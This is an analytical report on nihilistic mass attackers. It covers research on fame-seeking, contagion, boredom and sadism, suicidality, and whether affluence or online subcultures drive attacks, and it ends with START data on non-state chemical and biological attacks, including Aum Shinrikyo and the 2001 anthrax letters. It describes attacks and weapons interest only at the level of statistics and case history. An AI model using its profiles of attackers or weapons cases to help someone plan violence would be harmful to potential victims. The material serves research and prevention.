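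Fame-seekers also seem to like novelty. The Good Men Project's *Mass Shooters Seeking Fame Aim for Surprise* describes how a team led by Maurizio Porfiri, an engineer at New York University, analyzed 189 shootings. Fame-seekers tended to choose unusual places and victims, and surprise brought them more fame even after the team accounted for the number of deaths. All the cases were shootings, so it is unclear whether fame-seekers also prefer novel weapons.

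The audience has changed since the early cases, when killers hoped for newspaper coverage and films. *True Crime Community*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that attackers from that community mainly address other members. This kind of fame is closer to acceptance by a small group than to celebrity. These attackers copy a dead killer's shirt or hand gesture, a reference that only insiders recognize. The Antioch attacker wrote in his journals that he was delighted that one of the Madison attacker's accounts had followed him.

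### Does one attack lead to another?

If some killers want fame, publicity for one of them might encourage the next. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, looked for this effect in the dates of 232 American mass killings from 2006 to 2013. In their model, the expected number of killings on a given day is a background rate plus a contribution from each earlier killing, which shrinks exponentially over time.

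In the best-fitting model, each mass killing with guns led to an average of 0.30 further killings, and the added risk lasted 13 days on average. Because that figure is below one, chains of killings die out, and each initial killing leads to a total of 0.43 more. The estimate for school shootings was similar, at 0.22. These estimates are imprecise, and for killings with guns the data are compatible with anything from 0.12 to 0.56. Towers and colleagues had no measure of news coverage. They inferred its role partly because the clusters were spread across the country rather than confined to one area.

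In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Lankford and Tomek compared the clusters of mass killings in those years with 500 sets of random dates and found no evidence of short-term contagion. They also found none when they compared killings that drew different amounts of public attention. *Random Acts of Violence?* extends the period to October 2016 and reports that 323 mass killings were spread evenly over time.

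These studies may define "mass killing" too broadly to settle the matter. The term covers any incident with at least four deaths, including cases where parents kill their families at home. Such parents have little interest in fame, so their cases could easily obscure an effect confined to a few young fame-seekers.

There is much better evidence that attackers copy particular people over months or years. Lankford and Silver found that the share of high-fatality attacks by someone who had cited or studied an earlier killer rose from 25% to 50% after 2010. The Evergreen attacker tried to recreate one of the Madison attacker's photographs. In November 2025, a 17-year-old allegedly set off bombs at his school in Indonesia, injuring 97 students, after posting a video that seemed to imitate the Madison attacker. The proposal to withhold attackers' names rests on cases like these. They show imitation,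 but not whether the imitators would otherwise have attacked in some other style or not at all.

### Boredom

The Finnish teenager wanted to do something "exciting", which suggests a more mundane motive, relief from boredom. Cruelty may provide that relief because it is stimulating. Pfattheicher, Lazarevic and colleagues tested the link between boredom and sadism in nine studies, reported in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*. They began with questionnaires. According to The Jerusalem Post, 1,780 people in the United States, Germany and Denmark took part, and those who were often bored were more likely to enjoy hurting or humiliating others.

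Questionnaires can't show that boredom is the cause, so the researchers also ran experiments in which they made people bored. The Psychologist describes one in which 129 volunteers handed in their phones and sat in cubicles, where some watched a waterfall for 20 minutes and others watched a documentary about the Alps. Each cubicle had a coffee grinder and three maggots, each in a cup with a name on it, and the researchers told the volunteers they could shred the maggots during the film. The volunteers who watched the waterfall did most of the grinding, Medical Xpress (2022) reported, although the researchers had made sure no maggots were harmed. In two online experiments, volunteers could add to a stranger's payment or cut it, and the bored ones were more likely to cut it.

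Pfattheicher and colleagues found that when volunteers had other options, boredom increased cruelty only among those who already had a taste for it. When they had nothing else to do, boredom increased cruelty in everyone, including people with little taste for it. A craving for novelty and excitement helped explain the result.

Shredding a maggot takes a few seconds and carries no penalty, whereas shooting up a school takes weeks or months of preparation, most of it probably tedious, and usually ends with the attacker dead or in prison. The experimenters also took away participants' phones, which a bored teenager would still have. *I enjoy hurting my classmates* covers 1,038 pupils, a more relevant group, and again links boredom at school to sadistic acts. But sadistic behaviour was rare even among those pupils, and nobody in these studies tried to kill anyone.

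Boredom may explain how people reach violent communities better than it explains why a few of them kill. The West Point article reports that fans of mass killers often move to more extreme forums when the ordinary material is no longer violent enough for them. That looks like the search for novelty that Pfattheicher and colleagues measured. It also fits ISD's view that most members of 764 treat violence as entertainment.

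### The "need for chaos"

The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux devised a "need for chaos" survey scale to ask people directly whether they want destruction. They see this need as a strategy of people who crave status and feel shut out from it, a view close to significance quest theory. In an early version of their work, about 24% of American respondents agreed that society should be burned to the ground. About 40% agreed that when they thought about political and social institutions, they could not help thinking "just let them all burn".

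The headline percentages overstate how many people resemble nihilistic attackers. Taken literally, they would mean that tens of millions of Americans want ruin. But a later study by Arceneaux and colleagues, published in 2021 and covering Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, found that some high scorers wanted to destroy in order to rebuild, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake. Wanting to rebuild is a political goal, and a fairly common one.

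Surveys are a poor way to find very rare people, because some respondents will agree with a violent statement as a joke or without reading it. If even one in a hundred did so, they would represent more than 2.5 million American adults, while the known nihilistic attacks and serious plots in 2025 numbered between 13 and 22. Careless respondents would therefore outnumber dangerous ones many thousands of times over. The scale is better suited to its original purpose of explaining why people spread hostile political rumours.

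### Death

Some attackers want to die and take others with them. *Trends and Recommendations* (Peterson and Densley, 2026) reports on 202 attackers since 1966, using the Violence Prevention Project's database of American shootings in which someone killed at least four people in public. During the attack, 35.5% of them killed themselves and another 20% provoked the police into killing them. Ordinary murderers seldom do either. Towers and colleagues put the suicide rate for all murderers at between 5% and 10%. Peterson and Densley conclude that these attacks often resemble a suicidal crisis with violence towards others added.

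The proportion of mass shooters who are suicidal may be growing. *Seasonality of Mass Shooting Events and Deaths by Suicide* cites a finding that 40.5% of mass shooters between 2000 and 2019 killed themselves or tried to, nearly double the share in the previous two decades. It adds that American mass shootings and suicides both peak in midsummer. Other kinds of violence also rise in warm weather, though, which weakens the shared season as evidence of a link.

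It is less clear how many were suicidal before they planned an attack. The Violence Prevention Project's *Research Summary* reports that 70% made suicidal statements or attempts before the shooting. Lankford and Silva, who started from the same database, counted only suicidality unrelated to the attack and found it in 43 of 123 cases, or 35%. Some records are surely incomplete, but the difference suggests that for many attackers, dying was part of the plan rather than the reason for it. An attacker may choose death to avoid prison, or because the killers he admires died.

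A wish to die also can't explain the murders, since tens of thousands of Americans kill themselves each year and almost all of them harm nobody else. *A Systematic Review Comparing the Pre-event Behaviours of Suicide by Mass Violence* suggests that suicidal people who blame others are more likely to attack, while those who blame themselves are more likely to kill only themselves. The Madison attacker did not fit neatly into either group, because her manifesto was full of loathing for both herself and humanity.

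The larger problem is that most people in the database are not nihilists. The project's summary attributes 35% of the cases to conflicts with other people, 26% to grievances about work, 16% to domestic or family trouble and 12% to hate or ideology. It has no category for nihilism. The figures on suicide therefore mainly describe people with a grievance, such as a man who shoots his colleagues after losing his job.

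### Are attackers getting younger?

Densley and Peterson think the typical attacker is changing. A few years ago they would have described an isolated middle-aged man in despair over a divorce or a lost job. They now see younger people, just as desperate but deeply involved in online communities, who believe violence is the only meaningful act left to them. Their leading example is an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. She had made a video game that simulated a mass shooting and belonged to a forum for gore videos.

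Their own database does not clearly show attackers getting younger. The average age is 33.9 for all attackers since 1966 and, by Lankford and Silva's figures, almost exactly the same for 2000 to 2024. Most of the new cases, including Madison, Minneapolis and Antioch, are not in the database because the attackers killed too few people. Tumbler Ridge had enough deaths but is excluded because it was in Canada. Among the deadliest attacks, the average age fell from 38 before 2010 to 30 afterwards, but that is based on only 34 incidents in Lankford and Silver's study.

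The evidence for a new type of attacker consists mainly of individual cases and ISD's counts of less deadly violence. The cases are real and strikingly alike, but they do not show that young nihilists have replaced the older kind of mass shooter, who still appears in the data.

### Does the meaning-seeking nihilist survive?

The meaning-seeking hypothesis holds that nihilistic attackers start from a feeling of insignificance, and there is decent evidence for that feeling. Lankford and Silva classed 56 of their 123 attackers as socially isolated. Of the isolated attackers, 37.5% sought fame, compared with 16.4% of the rest, and half had shown an interest in earlier mass killings, compared with a quarter of the rest. This pattern fits the idea that neglected people turn to violence for attention, but mental illness could also explain it. Mental illness was far more common among the isolated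 attackers and might produce both the isolation and the fantasies of fame. Even among the isolated attackers, most showed no sign of wanting fame.

Some attackers have said they expected violence to end their obscurity. One who killed six people in California in 2014 wrote, "Infamy is better than total obscurity." Others imagined films about themselves or promised that nobody would forget them.

However, these people describe wanting recognition. Hardly any of the statements Lankford collected are about life having no purpose. Densley and Peterson say that an attack both expresses and overcomes the belief that nothing matters, but that is their interpretation, and few attackers have put it that way. Kruglanski's theory can account for a desire for either purpose or recognition, because it defines significance partly as other people's respect. The difference still matters for predicting behaviour,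 because a person could find a purpose in private, but to be recognised they need witnesses who know who carried out the attack.

The hypothesis therefore holds up best in a narrower form. Some young attackers, above all those from the True Crime Community, feel overlooked and kill for the regard of a particular audience. Despair makes them willing to accept the consequences, since they do not expect to live. This account does not fit the Oregon boy well, since he reportedly felt trapped in 764. It also leaves out anyone who wants as many people as possible to die, with or without an audience. Such people would be the most worrying, and the studies of shooters contain little evidence about how many there are.

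### How far to trust a manifesto

Much of the evidence about motive comes from what attackers say about themselves, but Lankford found that only about half of the public shooters he studied from 1990 to 2010 left any explanation. Those who write are likely the ones who care most about an audience, so a collection of manifestos will make fame look like a more common motive than it is.

An attacker's silence is also hard to interpret. The man who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 destroyed his computer and left no manifesto. Lankford suspects that this was also a bid for fame, because the attacker had once written that the Columbine killers stayed popular because people kept speculating about them. Lankford may be right about this case, but if we treat both a manifesto and the lack of one as signs of a desire for fame, we can't use manifestos to test the theory.

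Manifestos have also become a genre. The man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 copied long passages from the manifesto of the Christchurch mosque attacker. The Madison attacker filled hers with pictures and short profiles of killers she admired. A teenager who writes that humanity is filth may believe it, or may have learned that manifestos include such statements. The text is good evidence of whom the writer wanted to impress, but weaker evidence of why they wanted to kill.

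What an attacker did without expecting an audience deserves more weight. Before a 2016 school shooting in Townville, South Carolina, the attacker looked up the deadliest US mass shootings on his phone, which supports his written boast that he would beat the Sandy Hook total. Statements after arrest can also help, although defendants have reasons to lie. In 1999, one school shooter told a psychiatrist that he had been thinking about how much attention the Columbine attack received and how much he might get if he did the same.

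## Does affluence produce more of them?

If some attackers kill because they feel they don't matter, prosperity might make such attackers more common. The argument is that as a society grows richer, fewer people attack out of need, but more live in comfort and security with nothing to strive for.

In a population of P people, the number of these attackers is P × m × v, where m is the share who lack purpose and v is the share of those people who become violent. For affluence to produce more attackers by leaving more people without purpose, it must raise m by a larger factor than it lowers v. If growth doubled m from 5% to 10% while better schools, policing and psychiatric care halved v, the number of attackers would stay the same.

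The hypothesis that affluence produces more nihilistic attackers can mean three things. The personal claim is that, within a country, people from richer families are more likely to become nihilistic attackers. The cross-country claim is that rich countries have more of these attackers per head than poor ones. The growth claim is that a country gets more of them as it becomes richer. Each could be true while the others are false. Only the growth claim implies that the danger will increase as the world gets richer.

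### Poverty and terrorism

Researchers have studied wealth and political violence for much longer than they have studied nihilistic attacks. After the September 11 attacks, many American leaders assumed that aid would reduce terrorism. "We fight against poverty because hope is an answer to terror," President George W. Bush said in 2002. Krueger and Malečková (2003) reviewed the evidence in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* and concluded that any connection between terrorism and poverty or schooling was indirect and probably quite weak.

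In a December 2001 poll of 1,357 Palestinians, support for armed attacks on Israeli targets was 90% among students and 87% among merchants, farmers and professionals, but 74% among the unemployed. Supporting attacks is very different from carrying them out, but there was a similar pattern among militants. *Education, Poverty, Political Violence and Terrorism* (Krueger and Maleckova, 2002) found that people above the poverty line, or with at least a secondary education, were more likely to take part in Hezbollah's militant activities in Lebanon. Israeli settlers who attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s came overwhelmingly from well-paid occupations.

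Later studies comparing countries found a more complicated pattern, but still no simple link between poverty and terrorism. Alberto Abadie (2006) found that poorer countries did not face a higher risk of terrorism once he took political freedom into account. Walter Enders, Gary Hoover and Todd Sandler (2016) found the most terrorism in countries between the richest and the poorest, a pattern that simply comparing rich and poor countries would miss. James Piazza (2011) found more domestic terrorism in countries whose minorities suffered economic discrimination. Such minorities are worse off than their neighbours, which can happen in a country at any income level.

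In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog also found signs of relative disappointment among Islamist militants. Nearly half of the militants whose field of study they could establish had studied engineering, several times the share expected by chance. They attribute this partly to a shortage of suitable jobs for the many ambitious engineers trained in the Middle East from the 1970s on. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good work, they were not overrepresented among militants. But engineers were also common among militants who grew up in the West, so Gambetta and Hertog think engineering also attracts some people with a strong liking for order and clear answers.

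These findings may not apply to nihilistic attackers. Krueger and Malečková suspect that suicide bombers act mainly out of passionate support for a movement, and that well-off, educated people may feel that support more strongly. A nihilistic attacker has no movement to support. Militant groups also choose their members. The groups behind Palestinian suicide bombings generally rejected anyone under eighteen and anyone whose family depended on his wages, and they may have preferred educated recruits as more reliable. The bombers' schooling therefore partly reflects what recruiters wanted. By contrast, nobody recruits for the True Crime Community, and 764 tests its applicants for cruelty.

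Hate crimes are a better comparison, because many of the offenders belong to no organization. Krueger and Malečková report that hate crimes in New York City between 1987 and 1995 did not rise and fall with the city's unemployment rate. Attacks on foreigners across 543 German counties were also unrelated to local unemployment, wages or schooling once the researchers controlled for the difference between the former East and West. These results don't support a strong effect of either hardship or affluence.

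### Money in the lives of mass shooters

Many mass shooters had money problems. FBI researchers James Silver, Andre Simons and Sarah Craun (2018) studied 63 people who carried out active shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Of the adults, 38% were unemployed, and about half of all the shooters were under financial strain. The official unemployment rate never went above 10% in those years, although it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Jasko and colleagues similarly found that failure at work predicted violence among political extremists.

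Attackers in Japan, one of the richest and safest countries, had similar troubles. A 2013 study by Japan's Ministry of Justice covered 52 people convicted of indiscriminate attacks. Few of them had steady work or a decent income, and many had poor relationships with family and friends.

None of this proves that a lack of money made anyone violent. Mental illness, for example, can cause a person to lose their job and also contribute to an attack. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by studying Swedish lottery players, because chance decides which players become richer. Winning did not significantly change a player's risk of a criminal conviction, and the researchers found no clear effect on delinquency among winners' children. Mass murder is far too rare to study this way. Still, if money had a large effect on violence in either direction, the lottery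 study would probably have found some sign of it.

There is almost no evidence that personal affluence produces nihilistic attackers, and little evidence about their finances at all. Many are still at school, so their own income doesn't show how well off they are, and nobody has published the family incomes of the people behind ISD's 16 incidents. The 18-year-old who attacked his school in Fagersta, Sweden, in August 2026 lived in a rich country, but court documents describe an upbringing marked by violence, threats and serious neglect, according to Wiredesk's *Sweden remands 18-year-old over school sword attack, announces safety commission* (2026).

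### Unemployment and inequality

Researchers have also compared places and periods. Pah, Hagan and colleagues (2017), in *Economic insecurity and the rise in gun violence at US schools*, merged six lists of American school shootings, checked each event against fixed criteria and ended up with 381 between 1990 and 2013. Shootings were more frequent in 1992–94 and 2007–13, which roughly matched the periods of high unemployment. The researchers modelled the expected number of shootings in a month as

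exp(β₀ + β₁ × unemployment rate + β₂ × summer)

where the summer term allows for the months when schools are mostly empty. More unemployment went with more shootings, and the relationship was very unlikely to be due to chance.

The model explained about 7% of the variation from month to month. The researchers calculated that even a perfect relationship would have explained only about 14%, because events this rare are so erratic. They found the same pattern within regions and in the six cities with the most shootings. On a scale where zero is a city's lowest unemployment in the period and one is its highest, unemployment averaged 0.51 in months with a shooting and 0.41 in months without. Changes in gun ownership did not match the periods of high violence.

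Pah and colleagues think that students expect education to lead to a job, and that some react violently when this expectation collapses. That is nearly the reverse of the affluence hypothesis. But it is not a theory of nihilistic attacks, since most of the shooters intended to harm one or two particular people, and only 6.3% of the incidents killed three or more.

The period also contains only two long spells of high unemployment, so another cause that coincided with both would produce the same result. Later years fit the theory poorly. US unemployment stayed near or below 4% in 2023 and 2024, yet the K-12 School Shooting Database, which uses a broader definition, recorded its two highest totals in those years. Pah and colleagues had expected shootings in schools below college level to stay roughly stable as the economy improved.

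Inequality is a more plausible cause than average income. Joseph Cabrera and Roy Kwon (2018) studied shootings that injured at least three people in 3,144 American counties from 1990 to 2015. The counties with the most shootings combined high inequality with high income. Cabrera and Kwon blame the unstable conditions that inequality creates, which are presumably worst for people who fall behind among wealthy neighbours. The link to high income doesn't show that affluence produces nihilistic attackers, because the study's definition of a mass shooting also includes many gang fights and disputes, and we can't tell from a county's average income whether the shooter was rich or poor.

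### Meaning in life across rich and poor countries

Inferring individuals' motives from averages for a whole place is the ecological fallacy. Suppose a rich country has 30 attackers, a poor country of the same size has ten, and all of them come from the poorest tenth of families in their country. Comparing the two countries would suggest that wealth makes people more likely to become attackers, even though none of the 40 was wealthy.

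This mistake is easy to make with the best evidence for the affluence hypothesis. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) analyzed a Gallup survey that asked about 140,000 people in 132 countries whether they felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in poor countries were more likely to say yes, even though people in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives. Rich countries also had higher suicide rates, and a country's suicide rate was linked more closely to a lack of meaning than to unhappiness.

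Within a country, however, richer people seem to find life more meaningful. Sarah Ward and Laura King (2016) found that Americans with higher incomes tended to report more meaning in life, and that the link was stronger among unhappy people. So even if a rich country has more people without purpose, they may well be its poorer residents.

Religion, rather than money, may explain why people in poor countries report more meaning in their lives. Oishi and Diener found that people in poor countries were more religious, and that this explained part of the gap in meaning between rich and poor countries. A country might therefore lose much of its sense of meaning if it became less religious while still poor, but very little if it grew rich and stayed religious.

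The suicide figures are hard to use. Many poor countries record deaths incompletely, and families have reason to hide a suicide where law or religion condemns it. Most people who kill themselves are also much older than the typical nihilistic attacker and harm nobody else. On average, rich countries have far fewer murders per head than poor ones. Oishi and Diener's work gives some reason to think that the share of people without purpose rises with national income, but it does not show how many of those people become violent.

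### From Sweden to the Philippines

Recent cases with signs of nihilism or imitation come from countries with very different income levels. If affluence were the main cause, attacks should be concentrated in rich countries. The table gives rounded World Bank figures for output per person in 2024.

| Country | Output per person | Attack | Possible online influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | $58,000 | Fagersta, August 2026 | Attacker dressed as an earlier Swedish killer |
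| Mexico | $14,000 | Teotihuacán, April 2026 | References to Columbine |
| Malaysia | $12,000 | Bandar Utama, October 2025 | Manifesto cited US school shootings |
| Indonesia | $5,000 | Jakarta, November 2025 | Replica guns marked with references to earlier attacks |
| Philippines | $4,000 | Tacloban, June 2026 | Suspected link to 764 |

The Fagersta attacker killed a 17-year-old girl and injured three other people with a sword. He wore nearly the same outfit as a man who had killed three people at a school in Trollhättan in 2015. The Trollhättan killer chose his victims out of hostility to immigration, but GNET's *No More Edits* (2026) argues that the Fagersta attacker admired the killer himself and did not share his purpose. He had spent two years collecting and editing material about mass murderers. Reuters' *Swedish police probe online networks after teenage girl killed* (2026) reports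 that police were investigating whether he belonged to online groups that promoted school violence.

A 27-year-old man killed a tourist and then himself at the Teotihuacán pyramids in Mexico on the anniversary of the Columbine shooting. He reportedly had an AI-generated picture of himself beside the Columbine killers. *From Columbine to Teotihuacán* (Mrozowska, 2026) identifies at least four other Mexican attacks since March 2024 with similar signs of imitation, and further attacks in Chile and Argentina. Attackers in the region now also copy one another. One of the Mexican attackers reportedly referred on Facebook to a 2019 school massacre in Suzano, Brazil. But Mexico's government attributed the Teotihuacán shooting mainly to the attacker's psychological condition.

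The evidence from the Philippines is less settled. Two students aged 14 and 15 opened fire at a school in Tacloban on 22 June 2026, and three fellow students died. Cepeda (2026) reported in *Philippines school shooting linked to online extremism* that experts thought it might be the country's first shooting linked to 764. In August, a 14-year-old in Zamboanga allegedly shot a student dead before killing himself. The Lowy Institute's *When violence is the objective* counts a September shooting in South Cotabato as the third deadly campus attack since June, and says investigators are still exploring whether nihilistic extremism played a part in some of these cases.

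Online culture explains this spread better than income does. *True Crime Community* counts 21 attacks and plots linked to that community in 2024 and 2025, in widely scattered countries, and finds that they clustered in time. National income changes too slowly to produce such clusters and can't explain why a teenager in Jakarta would imitate a girl from Wisconsin. RSIS's *Violence for Violence's Sake* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, links both the Jakarta bombing and the case of a 14-year-old Singaporean boy to the rise of malicious online subcultures. Yet output per person is more than fifteen times higher in Singapore than in Indonesia.

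The internet may also explain why so many of the attackers are children. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, observes that attackers aged 13 or 14 used to be very rare in South-East Asia, because few in-person recruiters would have considered anyone so young. A child who finds these communities online does not need a recruiter's approval.

Income could still matter indirectly, because economic growth pays for phones and internet connections. *What's behind the school violence haunting the Philippines* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that 60% of Filipino children aged 10 to 17 are now active internet users. If growth brings teenagers online and they then find violent communities there, growth would produce more attackers through internet access rather than through comfort or a lack of purpose. A government could address that cause by regulating platforms, without trying to give its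 citizens a sense of purpose.

Online culture is a much worse explanation of why one teenager attacks and another does not, because millions of Filipino children use the same apps and never hurt anyone.

### Guns, reporting and age

Any comparison between countries must account for confounders, which are other differences that affect the number of known attacks and may also vary with income. Access to guns is an obvious one. The Philippines has one of the highest rates of gun ownership in South-East Asia, while the Fagersta attacker used a sword. Guns make attacks deadlier, and researchers are more likely to notice deadlier attacks, whatever the attacker's motive.

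Reporting is probably a bigger problem. Mrozowska thinks researchers paid little attention to such violence in Spanish-speaking Latin America because they saw it as an American phenomenon. Some of the apparent spread may therefore be older violence that nobody had examined in this way. New official labels also make the violence appear to spread. Philippine police told senators in August 2026 that they had handled 74 cases of nihilistic violent extremism and rescued 42 minors. Those figures cover much more than attacks, and the category is disputed. In *‘Nihilism’ emerges in PH law enforcement*, de Villa quotes the head of a human rights group, who objects that officials have not established whether systematic actions or groups are behind the school crimes.

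Countries also have their own histories of violence. Risa Hontiveros, the senator who led the Philippine hearings, suspects that former president Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs made killing seem normal. Cepeda reports that a sociologist and a psychologist both warned against drawing a direct causal link, though the psychologist thought such a political climate could make aggression seem more acceptable.

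Age also affects the figures, because many members of the True Crime Community are teenagers, and teenagers usually make up a larger share of the population in poor countries. The Philippines has more than 20 million people aged 10 to 19, and Sweden has about 1.2 million. If all three deadly Philippine school attacks were nihilistic, the country's 2026 rate would be at most 0.15 attacks per million teenagers. The one attack in Fagersta gives Sweden a rate of about 0.8 per million. Sweden's rate is about five times higher, but the difference depends on a single 18-year-old, and the rate would have been zero if police had stopped him.

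There are too few cases to prove or disprove that richer countries produce more of these attackers. The cases do show that a country does not need to be rich to have them.

### Could AI add to their number?

A new argument in 2026 was that AI could create more violent people as well as give them new abilities. Automation may take away workers' income and status faster than governments can retrain them or extend benefits. When an algorithm refuses a claim or makes a job unnecessary, nobody in particular seems to have made the decision, so the person harmed may turn on someone visible, such as an executive or a local politician. AI companions and personalized feeds could also weaken the relationships that help people cope.

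Two incidents in April 2026 fit part of this account. Someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. The man had allegedly written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Both attackers apparently had a cause and chose their targets because of it. If AI leads to more attackers like them, those attackers will be political, and the affluence hypothesis is not about political attackers.

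A second route, through lost purpose, would lead to nihilism more directly. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. If Pah and colleagues are right about the importance of the step from school to work, losing entry-level jobs is especially worrying. But forecasts of job losses vary widely. In 2025, the World Economic Forum projected that economic and technological changes would displace 92 million jobs by 2030 and create 170 million new ones.

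Losing work does not usually make people violent, either. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. They found mostly resignation. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books and took less interest in politics. Hundreds of millions of people already worry about what AI will do to their jobs, but only a handful of known attackers have had a grievance about AI. Even if job losses made violence twice as likely, almost everyone affected would still be nonviolent.

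The opposite argument is that AI will make people so much richer that they have less to be angry about. Krueger and Malečková's evidence gives little reason to expect this of terrorists, but mass shooters may be different. The Violence Prevention Project attributes about a quarter of its cases to grievances about work, and some of those attackers might never have attacked if they had not faced financial ruin. The number of mass killers could then fall while nihilists became a larger share of them.

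Abundance would do much less for people who want recognition, because status is relative and only a few people can be admired more than their peers. Past experience is a poor guide to a world where incomes rise while work disappears, because people lose both income and work in a recession, and most lottery winners keep their jobs. Whether AI adds to the number of nihilistic attackers would probably depend on how widely the wealth is shared and whether people find other ways to be valued, and there is no good evidence yet about either.

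### Data that would decide

Researchers could test the personal claim fairly soon with better records. They would need the family income, schooling and employment of every known nihilistic attacker in a country, and of other people the same age. The Nordic countries already hold most of this information in national registers. Researchers would also need the same details for members of the attackers' online communities who never hurt anyone.

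To test the cross-country claim, one team would have to apply a single coding rule, such as ISD's, to several dozen countries. The team would also have to include foiled plots, search in local languages and calculate rates per teenager.

The growth claim is harder to test, because two things that both change over time can look connected when they are not. Arthur Raper reported in 1933 that lynchings in the American South had been more common in years when an acre of cotton was worth less, with a correlation of −0.53. Krueger and Malečková recount that the correlation disappeared when later researchers removed the long-term trends. Lynchings had been declining while the economy grew, but the year-to-year changes were unrelated. Rising incomes and rising counts of nihilistic attacks could easily look connected for the same reason, even if they are not.

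The small number of incidents also makes a change in their rate hard to detect. If the United States has about 16 nihilistic attacks and plots in a typical year, chance alone will often push the count as low as 10 or as high as 22. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting 25% increase, researchers would need about 18 years of consistent counts before the change and another 18 after it. This estimate assumes the incidents are independent. If attackers imitate one another, researchers would need more years of data.

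A quicker test would use places that gained fast internet access at different times but had similar economic growth. If attacks and plots rose soon after teenagers came online, in both rich and poor regions, online culture would be the better explanation. If they rose with income where internet access had not changed, that would be the first direct support for the affluence hypothesis. The Lowy Institute suggests that African countries, where young people are driving the growth in internet use, should study South-East Asia's experience before such violence becomes established in Africa. Researchers could start counting attacks and plots there now, while many teenagers are still offline.

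## Have such people sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons?

A few attackers without a clear cause have taken an interest in chemical or biological weapons. The Southport attacker made a crude toxin, although he killed with a knife. Most of what researchers know about CBRN attacks concerns other people, chiefly insurgents, jihadists, members of one Japanese cult, and criminals with private motives. Their record shows roughly how often people succeed with such weapons, but it is less useful for estimating how many nihilistic attackers would want one.

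### What the START databases contain

*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes three databases of CBRN cases that START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compiles from press reports, court papers and other public material. The main one lists 593 events from 1990 to 2024 involving groups or individuals outside any government. These include plots that never reached an attempt, and 284 were attacks or attempted attacks.

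Chemicals featured in 83.5% of those attacks, and 28 attacks, or about 10%, involved a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, which is a poison that comes from a living thing and can't spread from person to person. The last radiological attack was in 2009. About 3% of all events involved attempts to get nuclear material.

The attacks killed at least 546 people in 35 years, an average of fewer than two per attack, and injured at least 5,845. START knows of only 65 attacks (23%) that killed anyone. Binder gives 31.3%, which doesn't match his own counts. In another 28 attacks, the public record doesn't show whether the weapon killed anyone. At least 43% of the attacks took place during an insurgency, and all those since 2021 were in Russia or Ukraine. Ideologically motivated events have generally become rarer since about 2000.

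START sorts these events by ideology and has no category for nihilism:

| Motive | Events | Attacks or attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 |
| Cult | 44 | 27 |
| Criminal | 43 | 12 |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 |
| Animal rights, environmental or Sikh | 16 | 10 |
| Other | 20 | 12 |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 |

Nihilists may have carried out some of the 60 events with an unknown motive, but in many of them the police may never have found the culprit. A nihilistic attacker is more likely to be missing from the database, because START leaves out an event unless there is some reason to suspect an ideological element. This rule is probably one reason individuals acting alone account for only 14.2% of the events.

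START's second database lists 541 individuals, including criminals, going back to 1932. Of these, 184 acted alone, and START classifies 136 of them (74%) as criminals. Twelve of the loners killed at least five people each, and 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. These cases are a reason not to dismiss loners who lack an ideology or much formal training. But Binder doesn't describe the twelve individually, so we can't tell whether any of them hated people in general or whether they all had ordinary motives, such as money or revenge.

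The third database, still a prototype, gives a little more detail about criminal motives. It contains 71 events, mostly between 2014 and 2023, which killed at least 64 people and injured at least 3,180. Individuals were responsible for 87.3% of the events. Many released a chemical or toxin among the public to hurt an employer or a business rival. Some of the worst casualties were unintended, and came from ignorance or from indifference to who else might be harmed. Binder adds that criminals occasionally mean to cause general harm. These cases are the closest that START's records come to a nihilistic motive, but Binder doesn't count them.

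### Four cases

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) recount in *Existential Terrorism* that its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring on the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. After failing to win election to Japan's parliament, the cult turned to violence. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a machine to cause earthquakes. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

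Asahara wanted a catastrophe, but he expected something better to follow, with himself in charge. He so fails the rough test for a nihilist, which is whether the attack would have seemed worthwhile to him even if it changed nothing. The case is more useful as evidence about ability. His rich organisation, which had its own scientists, attacked a crowded, enclosed space and killed one person fewer than a man acting alone did in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, mostly by driving a truck into a crowd.

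If the FBI is right, Bruce Ivins had the ability that Aum lacked. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI concluded that Ivins, who did research on biological weapons for the US government, sent them alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

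Investigators suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme to which he had given much of his career. If so, he had a professional motive and no particular wish to be known. Whoever sent the letters used slogans from somebody else's ideology, such as "Death to America", as a disguise. Binder finds that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely rare and confined to criminal cases involving insiders. Ivins had decades of experience and access to a secure government laboratory, both of which a teenager who wants to kill strangers lacks.

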